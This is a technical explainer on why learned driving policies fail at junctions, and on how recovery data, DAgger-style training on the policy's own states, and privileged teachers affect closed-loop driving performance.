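Paired starts show when the drives separate but not why. To find the cause, Gao and colleagues selected turns that a policy normally passes and changed the car's pose at the junction entry. They either changed only its heading, by rotating it on the spot, or shifted it 5 cm sideways as a control. When they changed nothing, the simulation reproduced the original drive exactly.

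| Passed turns that now failed | py123d_garage, AlpaSim | Lao Siji, AlpaSim | WA-JEPA, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm shift | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| 2° toward the inside | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° toward the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 6° toward the inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° toward the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

A 4-degree rotation in the harmful direction made each policy fail between a fifth and a third of the turns. That direction was toward the inside of the turn for two policies and toward the outside for WA-JEPA. Gao and colleagues had decided in advance what result would support a causal role for heading, and the inward rotation met that standard for Lao Siji but not for WA-JEPA.

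The 5 cm shift shows that a small disturbance alone doesn't ruin a turn. We can't conclude that heading matters more than position, though, because without a correction, a car that points 4 degrees off its path is 70 cm to the side after 10 m, while the shifted car is still 5 cm off. A fair comparison would need a larger shift.

Errors of this size can come from the policy's own plans. In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced the policy's plan for half a second with one that placed the car 1.8 m too far toward the inside of the turn 2 seconds ahead, about as far off as py123d_garage's own wrong plans. When the policy regained control, the car's heading was off by 3 to 6 degrees, but the car had moved sideways by at most 10 cm. py123d_garage then failed 6 of 16 turns and Lao Siji failed 11 of 27. Neither policy's first new plan steered back.

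### Turning the plan

The opposite experiment started from failed turns. Gao and colleagues rotated each plan by the car's current heading error relative to the human's path before the controller received it. If the car pointed one degree too far left, they turned the plan one degree to the right. As a control, they rotated plans by the same angles but chose left or right at random.

| Failed turns that now finished without incident | py123d_garage, AlpaSim | Lao Siji, AlpaSim | Three policies, Odyssey |
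|---|---|---|---|
| Heading correction | 7 of 10 | 9 of 19 | 20 of 42 |
| Heading and sideways correction | 6 of 10 | 9 of 19 | 17 of 42 |
| Same angle, random sign | 0 of 10 | 2 of 19 | 1 of 42 |

Altogether, the heading correction rescued 36 of 71 turns and the control rescued 3. The median rotation was 0.7 degrees per plan on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. Such small rotations are enough because the correction applies to every new plan until the car points the right way.

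This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, but it can't be used as a remedy because no policy knows the human's path. It shows that a small, consistent correction was missing and would have been enough in half of these turns. It doesn't explain why the policies didn't make that correction. The Odyssey turns were also a selected group in which the car had run wide, 14 each for py123d_garage, WA-JEPA and Lao Siji.

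Both experiments cover only three policies, and the results depend on the controller, the software that follows a policy's plan. With an AlpaSim-style controller on Odyssey, Lao Siji cleanly drove only 6 of 12 turns it had managed with the original controller. It became better at surviving outward rotations and worse at surviving inward ones. Whether a policy is more vulnerable to inward or outward rotations therefore depends partly on the controller, and the results do not suggest one mechanism shared by all policies.

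### Why straight roads forgive more

On Odyssey, the policies py123d_garage, WA-JEPA, DrivoR and Lao Siji completed 87 to 91% of straight stretches as long as a typical turn, but only 33 to 56% of the turns. UniAD and AutoVLA also had trouble on straight road, completing 54% and 67% of the straight stretches.

Geometry explains part of the difference. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal-Motion-Aware Lateral Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the rate at which the direction of a path with radius R changes for a car that follows it at speed v:

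turning rate of the path = v/R

A car's heading error changes at the car's turning rate minus v/R, where v is its speed and R is the path's radius. On a straight road, R is infinite, so the error doesn't grow while the wheels are straight. On a curve, the policy has to keep turning the car at a rate of v/R to avoid adding error.

To follow a quarter turn with a radius of 10 m at 5 m/s, a car must turn at 29 degrees per second for 3.1 seconds. A car that turns 5% too slowly throughout ends up 4.5 degrees behind. One that starts to turn half a second late is already 14 degrees behind when it begins. On a straight road, neither mistake has any effect, because the correct turning rate is zero.

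The policy also has less time to recover in the junction. At 5 m/s, a heading error of 4 degrees makes the car drift sideways at 0.35 m per second, the same rate as a 1-degree error at 20 m/s. On a straight road, a policy can take two seconds to correct that drift while the lane ahead stays the same, but in the junction most of the turn is over by then.

These failures therefore only partly fit the usual picture of compounding error, in which small mistakes add up over a long drive. The policies do perform worse in states they reached themselves, but on the approach they remove most of the error they start with, so ρ in the one-number model of error growth is below 1 there. In the junction, the correction is sometimes too weak for the new error that the turn adds. The relevant horizon is a few seconds. The cause of the weak correction is unknown, and training Lao Siji on deliberately displaced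 cars did not fix the problem.

### Other explanations

Gao and colleagues tried to make failed turns succeed by removing other possible causes of failure. Each test had a control change of similar size, such as moving the starting position by 5 cm.

| Change | Policy | Turns rescued | Rescued by the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn command 40 m before the junction | DrivoR | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
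| | UniAD | 0 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
| Target points on the human's path | py123d_garage | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| New plan at every simulator step | py123d_garage | 3 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| | WA-JEPA | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Entry speed no higher than the human's | Lao Siji | 5 of 17 | 1 of 20 |
| | DrivoR | 1 of 7 | 1 of 8 |

Better target points, which should prevent the corner cutting described in *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models*, fixed only two more failed turns than the control did. With a dozen turns per test, such results rule out a dominant cause but not a small one. Slow reactions don't explain the failures either. When Gao and colleagues briefly withheld a policy's new plans after rotating the car, almost no additional turns failed, and some that had failed before passed.

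UniAD's plans often contain sharp kinks that no car could follow, but these kinks are as common on the turns it passes as on those it fails. Such plans therefore do not predict which turns UniAD fails, although Zhang and colleagues favor them as the explanation for part of the closed-loop gap.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, attribute most of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance to the training objective. Training rewards a complete plan, but a car in closed loop carries out only the beginning of each plan before making a new one. They found that open-loop and closed-loop scores agreed much less once the simulated drive was longer than the plan. Changes in how the images looked also hurt performance, but the researchers could largely correct for this. Their definition of objective mismatch includes not training on states that the policy itself reaches,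 so it overlaps with compounding error, and the two explanations are hard to test against each other.

Entry speed is the only explanation in the table that Gao and colleagues leave open. Limiting the car to the human's entry speed rescued 5 of Lao Siji's 17 failed turns, but in 4 of those the car still left the lanes of its route while staying on the road. The limit made no difference for DrivoR. The human's entry speed was still above the range in which DrivoR follows its turn command, so the limit could not correct the fault that the false speed reading had exposed.

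## Does it help to train on deviations made on purpose?

A policy that corrects its errors too weakly may have had too few examples of corrections in training. Engineers can add more with *recovery data*, training examples that start with the car deliberately off course and show how to steer back. The idea is almost as old as learned driving. In *ALVINN* (1989), the first paper on the self-steering van, Pomerleau warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

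### Fifteen images from one

The first ALVINN network learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes that placed the van at many positions and angles. For each scene, it was trained to choose the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 m ahead. The network drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400 m path through woods. But the scenes took about six hours to generate, and drawing multi-lane or off-road scenes would have been far too complex, so Pomerleau had the network learn from a person at the wheel instead.

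Recordings of a good driver contain almost no recoveries. The driver could swerve on purpose, but the network would then imitate the swerves as well as the recoveries unless someone cut the swerves out of the recordings.

Pomerleau's solution, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, was to use software to make 14 extra copies of each camera image, altered to look as if the van were up to 1.25 m to either side of its true position and rotated by up to 6 degrees. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction in steps of 0.25 m.

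Each copy also needed a new steering label. The software assumed that the correct command was the one that would bring the displaced van to the point the person had been steering toward, a fixed distance ahead. If the person was driving straight and the van appears x meters to one side, the arc to a point L meters ahead has the radius

R = (L² + x²) / (2x)

With L = 7 m, a van half a meter off center gets an arc with a radius of 49 m, and a van one meter off gets an arc about twice as sharp, with a radius of 25 m.

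The network learned in about five minutes while a person drove at 4 mph. It then steered the van at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed, on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Some drives covered half a mile and ended at a dead end or a difficult junction.

Pomerleau (1993), in *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving*, also compared training with and without the displaced copies. The network trained only on the camera's own images quickly left the road, while the one trained with displaced copies completed the test section. Both trained on the same number of images, so the difference was not due to the amount of training.

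However, a network trained on the shifted copies could still rely on features outside the road. On one poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network drove well in the direction it had learned. In the other direction, the van swerved from side to side because the network had relied on the ditch, which was now on the left. Shifting an image moves the ditch and the road together, so training on the copies could not stop the network from relying on the ditch.

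### What a warped image gets wrong

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA updated the method. They mounted three cameras behind the windshield. The left and right cameras recorded real views from two displaced positions, and software simulated the other shifts and all rotations by warping the image from the nearest camera. The size of each displacement was random, with a standard deviation twice that of human drivers. The label for each of these images was the steering that would return the car to the desired position and heading in two seconds.

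Turning a camera on the spot is easy to simulate because a point's movement in the image doesn't depend on its distance from the camera. The software only lacks the strip that comes into view at the edge. A sideways shift moves nearby things more than distant ones in the image, so the software needs the distance to every point. Bojarski and colleagues didn't have these distances, so they treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away.

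Treating every pixel as ground is correct for lane lines on a flat road but wrong for anything that stands above it. Suppose a camera 1.5 m above the road records a parked car 10 m ahead. The software mistakes a point 1 m up the car's body for a patch of ground 30 m away. If the camera moves 0.5 m sideways, that point should move 44 pixels in a 1,024-pixel-wide image covering 60 degrees, but the warp moves it only 15. For a 2 m shift, the point should move 177 pixels, but the warp moves it only 59. The bottoms of the tires move correctly, so the car looks more slanted as the shift grows. The warp also can't fill in surfaces that were hidden from the original camera.

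Bojarski and colleagues write that these distortions were not a big problem for training. This is plausible for their task, since they trained only on frames in which the driver stayed in a lane. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as they assumed in their simulator, a person had to step in about once every five minutes. The network also drove 10 miles of highway without any intervention. But they didn't report results for a network trained without displaced images. Their simulator used the same warping, so it couldn't show whether the distortions did harm.

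### Noise while the expert drives

Another way to get views from a displaced car is to add noise to the expert's steering, the method Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analyzed. The camera images then need no warping, and the expert's own commands serve as the labels. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, describes collecting data with such disturbances, which began at random moments.

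*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) gives some evidence that training on deliberate deviations helps. The training data were two hours of human driving in the CARLA simulator, including roughly 12 minutes with noise deliberately added to the steering. A policy trained without the noisy data completed 56% of its drives in the training town and 22% in a second town. The paper reports that adding even a small amount of noisy data improved performance dramatically. However, the person driving found strong noise exhausting.

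The noise also has to be of the right size. If it is too weak, the expert never demonstrates the recoveries that the policy will need, and if it is too strong, the data contain mostly situations that the policy would never reach. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, set the noise to match the policy's own errors. For a single steering command, their estimate is

σ² = average of (policy's angle − expert's angle)²

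The final policy's errors can't be measured until all the data are collected, so DART alternates between collecting demonstrations, training a policy and updating the noise to match that policy's errors. It can also scale up its estimate of the errors, because a policy usually makes larger errors in the states it reaches when driving than in the states the expert reaches.

Laskey and colleagues tested DART on simulated walking and running robots and on a real robot that had to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cupboard, but not on driving. Four people demonstrated the task for the real robot, which succeeded in 79% of attempts after training with DART and 49% after ordinary behavior cloning. When the researchers doubled the variance of the noise, the success rate was 72%, possibly because people found it harder to demonstrate the task well. The theory behind DART assumes that noise does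 not change how the expert acts, but an exhausted driver may well act differently.

Matching the size of the errors may not be enough for a car, because DART draws new noise at every step while a policy can make the same error many times in a row. In the earlier example, a constant front-wheel error of a twentieth of a degree moved a car about a meter off its line in four seconds. Random errors of the same typical size, drawn 20 times a second, mostly cancel out and would move it only about 13 cm, so the expert would demonstrate much smaller recoveries than the policy needs.

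*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) estimates the policy's error separately for each moment of a demonstration, because an average over the whole demonstration can hide the directions in which the policy tends to err.

### Redrawing the scene

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, avoided the image problem by giving their policy a map-like drawing from above instead of camera images. A separate perception system made the drawing from the sensor data, showing lanes, traffic lights, the planned route, and other road users as boxes. Displacing the car then only requires redrawing the map around its new position.

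A policy trained by imitation alone on 30 million recorded examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, still got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it. To create recovery data, the software kept the start and end of a recorded path, moved the midpoint by up to half a meter lengthwise and sideways, and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth path through these points and discarded paths with curves too sharp to drive. The policy learned to reproduce the part of the path after the midpoint. Displaced examples counted only a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the policy would not learn to veer off course itself.

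A smooth path back is not necessarily a safe one, since no person drove it and it may run through a parked car. Bansal and colleagues kept such examples on purpose and added penalties for bad outcomes. Their collision penalty is

(1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

where W and H are the width and height of the drawing in pixels, B is the predicted likelihood that the policy's car will cover a pixel, and Obj is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. The human recordings contain no collisions, so the displaced examples give this penalty something to act on. The finished policy drove a real car through turns and past stop signs. However, its exact drawings depend on the perception system, which has to interpret the camera's view from a displaced car.

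If a policy works directly from camera images, large displacements require a 3D scene, which gives a parked car the correct perspective from any position. A flat-ground warp cannot do this. RAP (Lan Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses rasterization, which draws a 3D scene from simple geometric shapes. SimScale (Haochen Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses large-scale simulation based on real driving. Gao and colleagues count SimScale among the work whose NAVSIM scores approach or exceed the human driver's. But NAVSIM is a weak test of recovery, because a policy's errors never build up over a whole drive in it.

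### Coverage from many short drives

Recovery data might be unnecessary if ordinary demonstrations covered enough situations. For *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) generated 448 short drives, 3.3 hours in total, with CARLA's autopilot as the expert. A program listed the possible starting points and the turns available from each, and kept a drive only if the autopilot had made a turn that was still needed. Each drive started up to 0.25 m off the lane center and up to 3 degrees off the lane's direction. These offsets were meant to add variety, but they also made every drive begin with a small correction.

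The trained policy drove alone on the road for hours without a collision, including on routes that were not in the training data. Kieto also saw it leave the road and return, although the data contained no recoveries from errors that large. These observations come from watching the policy drive. Kieto did not count successes and failures or train a comparison policy without the displaced starts.

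Another explanation is that the policy received 25 points along the lane center, computed from the simulator's exact map and the car's exact position. If the car is a meter right of the lane center, the points are a meter to its left, even when the camera image is unfamiliar. Kieto proposes two experiments to separate the two explanations. One would remove these points. The other would start policies up to 3 m and 30 degrees off the lane, comparing those trained without displaced starts, with small ones, and with explicit recovery data.

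### A controlled test at junctions

Gao and colleagues ran a more rigorous test on Lao Siji, the policy that often corrects too little in the middle of a turn. About a tenth of the examples in each of its training steps were already human recordings viewed from shifted positions, so the test measures the effect of adding more deviations, targeted at junctions.

They let the policy drive in AlpaSim's training scenes and pushed the car sideways or rotated it, on the approach to junctions and inside them. A program with exact map data then provided a path back to the lane as the label for 9,091 of the states that followed within 1.5 seconds of a push. Lao Siji trained for another 12,000 steps, and these examples made up a quarter of the data in each step. A control version trained for the same number of steps without the new data.

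| | Control | With recovery data |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed turns driven without incident, AlpaSim | 14 of 27 | 23 of 27 |
| Ordinary turns passed, Odyssey | 60% | 58% |
| Ordinary turns passed, HUGSIM | 52% | 34% |
| Shift of the plan when the route input moves 1.75 m | 30 cm | 67 cm |

The policy clearly learned to recover from pushes. On turns without a push, it did not improve on any of the three benchmarks, and it got considerably worse on HUGSIM. The AlpaSim turns, which the table leaves out, showed no measurable difference. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the HUGSIM drop is uncertain, but the policy also did worse there than two other control versions.

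The last row of the table suggests that the policy learned to steer by its distance from the route instead. The route input was accurate during data collection, so after a push, this distance gave the required correction directly. Using it was easier than working out the car's position from the image. Odyssey's route follows the road only roughly and lies outside the correct lane at many corners. Gao and colleagues retested Lao Siji on 12 Odyssey turns that it had driven cleanly before the extra training. After training on the recovery data, it drove only 2 of them cleanly with Odyssey's route, but 11 with a route that followed the lane. Like the ditch for ALVINN, the route was a reliable cue in the training data but misleading elsewhere.

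### An unreliable route and a longer control

Gao and colleagues then tried to make the policy rely less on the route. In two thirds of a new set of drives, they shifted the route by up to 3 m and added smaller random errors, but the labels still led back to the true lane. They also used larger pushes of 2 to 15 degrees or 0.5 to 2 m. A policy trained on these data no longer followed a shifted route more than the control did, and it still drove 21 of the 27 pushed turns without incident. It drove 6 of the 12 Odyssey turns cleanly with the original, inaccurate route.

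Some of the early gain from training on deliberate deviations may have come from longer training. Gao and colleagues trained two versions this way from three copies of Lao Siji with different random seeds, and both versions passed more Odyssey turns than the copies they started from. They also did better than control versions, but the controls had trained for only 6,000 extra steps instead of 12,000. A control trained for 12,000 steps passed 9.2 percentage points more Odyssey turns than the shorter control, without any new data.

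| Difference in Odyssey turns passed, in percentage points | 18 rounds of pushes | 4 rounds of pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with Lao Siji before the extra training, three seeds | +8.2 | +9.4 |
| Compared with the 6,000-step controls, three seeds | +9.0 | +10.5 |
| Compared with the 12,000-step control, one seed | 0.0 | +5.1 |

Neither difference in the last row is distinguishable from zero, and neither version improved results on HUGSIM or on AlpaSim's ordinary turns. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent gain came from longer training. That is the best reading of the data, but it rests on one control run, and the results are consistent with a true gain of up to 9 points for one version and 15 for the other. These versions were also selected from a series of 37 training experiments, which is likely to produce a few good results by chance even if none of the changes worked.

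Adding recovery data often also means more training or more varied data, so an experiment must control for both to show that the deviations themselves helped. Among the older studies, Pomerleau's comparison kept the number of training images equal, but Bojarski and colleagues reported no such control.

### When pushes resemble a policy's own errors

On an ordinary stretch of lane, the car's sideways offset and heading error describe most of what can go wrong. Engineers can cover the plausible range of both and easily calculate the correct response. Recovery data can then supply the wide, even spread of expert examples that, in the theory of Simchowitz and colleagues, keeps errors from growing exponentially. ALVINN and NVIDIA's network both did well at this kind of driving.

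Junctions are harder to cover with deliberate deviations because speed, the timing of the turn and road layout also matter, and because policies err in different ways. When UniAD left the road or hit something on the HUGSIM turns, it was on the inside of the turn in 81% of cases, while Alpamayo 1.5 was on the outside in 94% of its failures. Deviations that prepare one of these policies for its usual errors would mostly not prepare the other.

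The size of the pushes is probably not the whole problem. Gao and colleagues' original pushes rotated the car by at most 2 degrees inside the junction, an error that usually doesn't make policies fail anyway. Their later pushes of up to 15 degrees covered the dangerous range, but performance on ordinary turns still didn't measurably improve.

A more likely difference is the cause of the error. A push is external and brief, so the policy only has to learn how to recover from it. A policy that drifts by itself has usually misjudged the current view, and it may misjudge the next one in the same way. Recovery data correct that misjudgment only if they include the views where it happens. Lao Siji also processes pairs of consecutive images, so it could learn to respond to the sudden jump that a push causes, which is absent when the car drifts gradually. Nobody has tested this explanation.

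Before training on deliberate deviations, engineers can check whether they match the policy's own. They can let the policy drive, record its offset, heading and speed at each point of a turn, and compare these with the deviations they plan to use. But the recording already contains the states that the policy reaches by itself, so they could label those instead.

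## What changes when the policy trains on states from its own driving?

Engineers can let a policy drive and have an expert label each state it reaches with the right action. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, and most later methods are variations on it.

### DAgger step by step

Write π* for the expert and π̂_i for the learned policy at the start of round i. The algorithm runs as follows:

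1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂_1.
2. In round i, drive with the mixture π_i = β_i·π* + (1 − β_i)·π̂_i. At each step, the expert acts with probability β_i and the learned policy acts otherwise.
3. Drive for T steps, once or several times, and record every state the car reaches.
4. For each of these states, record the action the expert would choose there, no matter which driver was in control.
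5. Add the new pairs to D and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

The usual choice is β_1 = 1, so the expert drives the first round alone and π̂_2 is an ordinary behavior-cloned policy. In the simplest version, the learned policy does all the driving from the second round on. Ross and colleagues found that this often works best, but early policies can collect repetitive data. In the game Super Mario Bros., early policies often got stuck against an obstacle, probably collecting many nearly identical frames. When the expert still took half of the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, Mario got slightly further, 3,030 units per stage instead of 2,980. A car that won't leave a green light would also fill its dataset with nearly identical frames.

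### What the guarantee promises

In the bound J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε, ε is the policy's error rate in its own states. DAgger replaces this rate with one that engineers can estimate. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the states from all N rounds. If N is of the order of uT, apart from logarithmic factors, at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

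J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the drive, and u is still the largest extra cost of one wrong action.

The proof comes from online learning, the study of programs that must act before they find out the right answer. In each round, the current policy drives into states that were not in its training data, and its loss is its error on those states. They are then added to the data. The *regret* is how much the average of these losses exceeds ε_N. For suitable loss functions, retraining on all the data so far makes the regret shrink roughly as 1/N. The average loss therefore approaches ε_N, and at least one policy must do no worse than the average. Each policy's loss is measured on states it reached itself, so the result applies to its own driving.

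"Suitable" here means strongly convex, and the training loss of a deep network is not strongly convex. The guarantee also applies to the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last, and it doesn't limit how large ε_N can be. If the network is too small, or the camera image lacks information the expert used to choose an action, ε_N stays large no matter how many rounds the engineers run.

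### A track without walls

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The kart moved at a fixed speed around a track floating in space, so it could fall off at any point, and the game would then put it back in the middle of the track. Five times a second, the policy shrank the screen image to 25 by 19 pixels and computed the steering as a weighted sum of the pixels' color values. A human player supplied the correct joystick position for each image. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images.

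As in Bagnell's racing game, extra laps by the human player did not help behavior cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from all rounds at random, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

All three methods used the same weighted sum, so the formula could keep the kart on the track, and behavior cloning failed because it lacked the right examples. Fifteen rounds is far fewer than the theory calls for. If we take uT at face value, a lap of 1,000 steps needs at least 1,000 rounds. However, the kart trained and raced on the same track, without traffic, and no other track was tested.

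### Who labels the states?

Gao and colleagues trained Lao Siji, their adaptation of openpilot, on 273,000 labeled states from its own driving. At five seconds per label, a person would need about 380 hours to label them all. Each retrained policy also reaches new states, which need labels too.

Labeling during the drive would be faster, but the person's steering wheel must not control the car, or the car would no longer reach the policy's own states. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) describes expert interventions during driving as expensive, unsafe or infeasible. The labels may also be bad, because people steer by watching how the view responds, like the volunteers who relied on the slant of the lane edges. Turning a disconnected wheel doesn't change the view, so a person can easily turn it too far or too late. This is only an inference from how people steer, and the human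 player's labels were good enough for the kart. Still, recent driving research mostly gets its labels from recordings or programs.

### Labels from the human's recording

The easiest substitute for an expert to obtain is the path that the human went on to drive. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) uses it to train models that predict the car's own path from a map and the positions of nearby road users. The model plans 6 seconds ahead from a recorded moment, and a simple simulation carries out the first 2 seconds. The model then plans again from wherever the car has ended up, and the training compares this new plan with the rest of the human's path. After another 2 seconds the procedure repeats. If the car has drifted half a meter to the right, the model gets an example of how to rejoin the human's path. The method needs no expert or rendered images, and it requires only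 two extra predictions per recording.

The following rates are for models that replan every half second in a 6-second test:

| | Collisions, ordinary training | Collisions, with own states | Off the road, ordinary training | Off the road, with own states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

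When the models planned once and followed that plan for all 6 seconds, ordinary training and training on the model's own states gave similar results. On nuScenes, frequent replanning raised the ordinary model's collision rate from 2.97% to 3.95%, even though it gave the model fresh information each time, because each new plan started from a state that the previous ones had produced. With training on its own states, the rate rose only from 2.96% to 3.08%.

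Training calculates how each change in the network's weights would alter the error. If this calculation runs back through the car's motion, training can reduce a later error by changing the earlier plan so that the car ends up somewhere easier. Yadav and colleagues suspect that the model then never learns to recover from where it is, and they stop the calculation from running back through the motion. Models trained without this restriction had the fewest collisions at exactly the replanning interval used in training. Models trained with it also did well at shorter intervals.

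The human's path is a reasonable target for 6 seconds, but it gets worse as the car falls behind or strays. It may lead through a gap in traffic that has since closed. Gao and colleagues tried the human path as the steering target in Lao Siji's 20-second drives. It brought no measurable gain, and a few more drives ended in a collision or off the road.

RoaD avoids some of this trouble by keeping the car close to the human's recorded path. At each step, the policy proposes several plans, and the simulator carries out the one closest to that path. The policy then trains on the resulting drive as if an expert had driven it. According to the supplement to the conference version of *RoaD* (2026), the policy proposes 64 plans and the software compares their first 2 seconds with the recording. If even the closest plan is more than 3 m from the human's path, a recovery mode blends it into that path.

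In AlpaSim, RoaD raised the driving score by 41% and reduced collisions by 54% in scenes that the policy had not trained on. *Closed Loop Supervised Fine Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025) reports that CAT-K, an earlier method of this type for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, reduced collisions by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9% in a planning task. RoaD's drives also stay useful for a while, since collecting them only once gave a little over half of the improvement in realism that constant collection did on a benchmark for simulated traffic.

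The drawback is that RoaD trains on states near the human's path, which differ slightly from those the policy reaches without guidance. RoaD's recovery mode can also produce poor labels, because it blends two paths linearly, regardless of what lies between them.

### Labels from a program that knows the scene

In a simulator, a program can read the exact position of every lane and car, so it can choose an action in any state without interpreting an image. Researchers call such a program a *privileged teacher*. The 2019 paper *Learning by Cheating* gave its name to the two-stage method of building a driver that uses this information, then training a camera-based student to imitate it. The teacher can keep choosing actions for as long as needed while the student drives, which removes DAgger's practical obstacle wherever a good simulator exists.

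*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) trains the teacher and the student in separate simulators. The teacher's simulator draws no images and runs very fast. The teacher learns by trial and error, from rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The penalties do not end the drive, so the teacher also practices recovering from bad situations. Its training took about 30 hours on a single graphics card.

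The student then drives in AlpaSim. For each state it reaches, the software sets up the same situation in the teacher's simulator and lets the teacher drive on from there. The teacher's path over the next few seconds becomes the label. Da Col and colleagues applied this to two camera-based policies, LTFv6 and VaVAM, and changed only the planning part of each network. They gave the other training methods the same 1,669 scenes and tested on 441 others. The scores are percentages of full marks, and the distances are from the human's path:

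| | LTFv6, score | LTFv6, distance | VaVAM, score | VaVAM, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 26.5 | 4.34 m | 3.9 | 6.78 m |
| More training on human recordings | 12.8 | 0.60 m | 25.2 | 4.43 m |
| RoaD's recovery mode | 32.9 | 0.75 m | 30.7 | 4.92 m |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 1.67 m | 37.1 | 6.20 m |

More training on human recordings brought LTFv6's plans much closer to the human path but halved its driving score. VaVAM improved a lot when trained on the same recordings, so much of its improvement under OPTED probably comes from adapting to the simulator's images and roads. The comparison with RoaD covers only its recovery mode because LTFv6 and VaVAM each output a single plan, with no alternatives to choose from.

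The student's driving takes up almost all the training time. In a round of 32 scenes with VaVAM, driving took nearly nine minutes, labeling 13.5 seconds and training 6 seconds. The whole run took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. The student would need far more driving to learn by trial and error. In an experiment without images, OPTED's student reached 95% of the teacher's score after 6,800 drives, while a student learning from rewards took 6.2 million. However, the teacher had already used 22 million drives. OPTED does this trial-and-error learning in a simulator where driving takes little compute, and several students can then learn from the same teacher.

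### A teacher made of geometry

Lao Siji's teacher is a short calculation on a map. It corrects only the steering and needs no training. Gao and colleagues started with openpilot, which keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but doesn't take a route as input and can't turn at junctions. They froze its vision encoder, the 353 million parameters that turn camera images into a compact description of the scene. They trained the 16 million parameters that turn this description into a plan and added 3 million for the route and the car's own motion. These 19 million parameters make up 5% of the network.

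The first version learned from human recordings alone, some of them viewed from displaced positions. In each of the five DAgger rounds that followed, the policy drove once through every training scene, and Gao and colleagues kept the states up to its first serious mistake. They then trained a fresh copy of openpilot on everything collected so far. One complete run took about 34 hours on a single graphics card, mostly for simulated driving, and the final training took one hour.

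The teacher aims for the middle of the correct lane, shifted by up to half a meter to match the human's position in it. From the car's current state, it draws a fifth-degree polynomial that removes the offset and the heading error in 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds. It uses the shortest of these times that keeps the sideways acceleration within 4 m/s². For a car d_0 meters from a straight line and moving parallel to it, the standard curve of this kind is

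d(t) = d_0 · (1 − 10τ³ + 15τ⁴ − 6τ⁵), with τ = t/t_end

Its peak sideways acceleration is about 5.8·d_0/t_end². A car 1.2 m off its line can return in 2 seconds with a gentle peak of 1.7 m/s², and the 2-second curve remains acceptable for offsets up to 2.8 m.

The teacher gives no label if the car is more than 5 m or 60 degrees off the line, or if the path back would pass an obstacle more closely than the human did. Along that path, it keeps the speeds from the policy's own plan, or raises them when the car is needlessly slow. It never lowers them, so the policy doesn't learn to brake from these labels.

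Two of the five rounds used no teacher. For their states, Gao and colleagues only penalized plans that came too close to something:

loss = max(0, 0.3 m − d)

where d is the distance from the car's planned outline to the nearest road edge or road user in its way. A plan that passes a curb at 10 cm has a loss of 0.2, and one that passes at 30 cm has none. Training can reduce this loss only by moving the plan sideways. Otherwise the policy could have learned to stop short of every obstacle.

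The rule-based layer that sets the car's speed takes the lowest of three values:

v = min(v_set, v_curve, v_lead)

The first comes from the policy's plan or the car's speed when the policy took control, whichever is higher. The second is √(a/κ), which limits the sideways acceleration to a on a path with curvature κ. For example, a limit of 2 m/s² would allow 4.5 m/s on a turn with a 10 m radius. The third keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, using openpilot's own estimate of where that car is.

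### What the policy learned from its own states

Gao and colleagues counted the drives that scored zero in their 433 AlpaSim test scenes, always with the same speed layer:

| | Left the road or route | Hit something in front | Other | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot, unmodified | 132 | 38 | 77 | 0.377 |
| After training on human recordings | 56 | 15 | 20 | 0.766 |
| After five rounds on its own states | 16 | 15 | 4 | 0.907 |

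The five rounds removed almost three quarters of the remaining steering failures but none of the front collisions, as one would expect from labels that correct steering but not braking. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds, and the fifth made no measurable difference.

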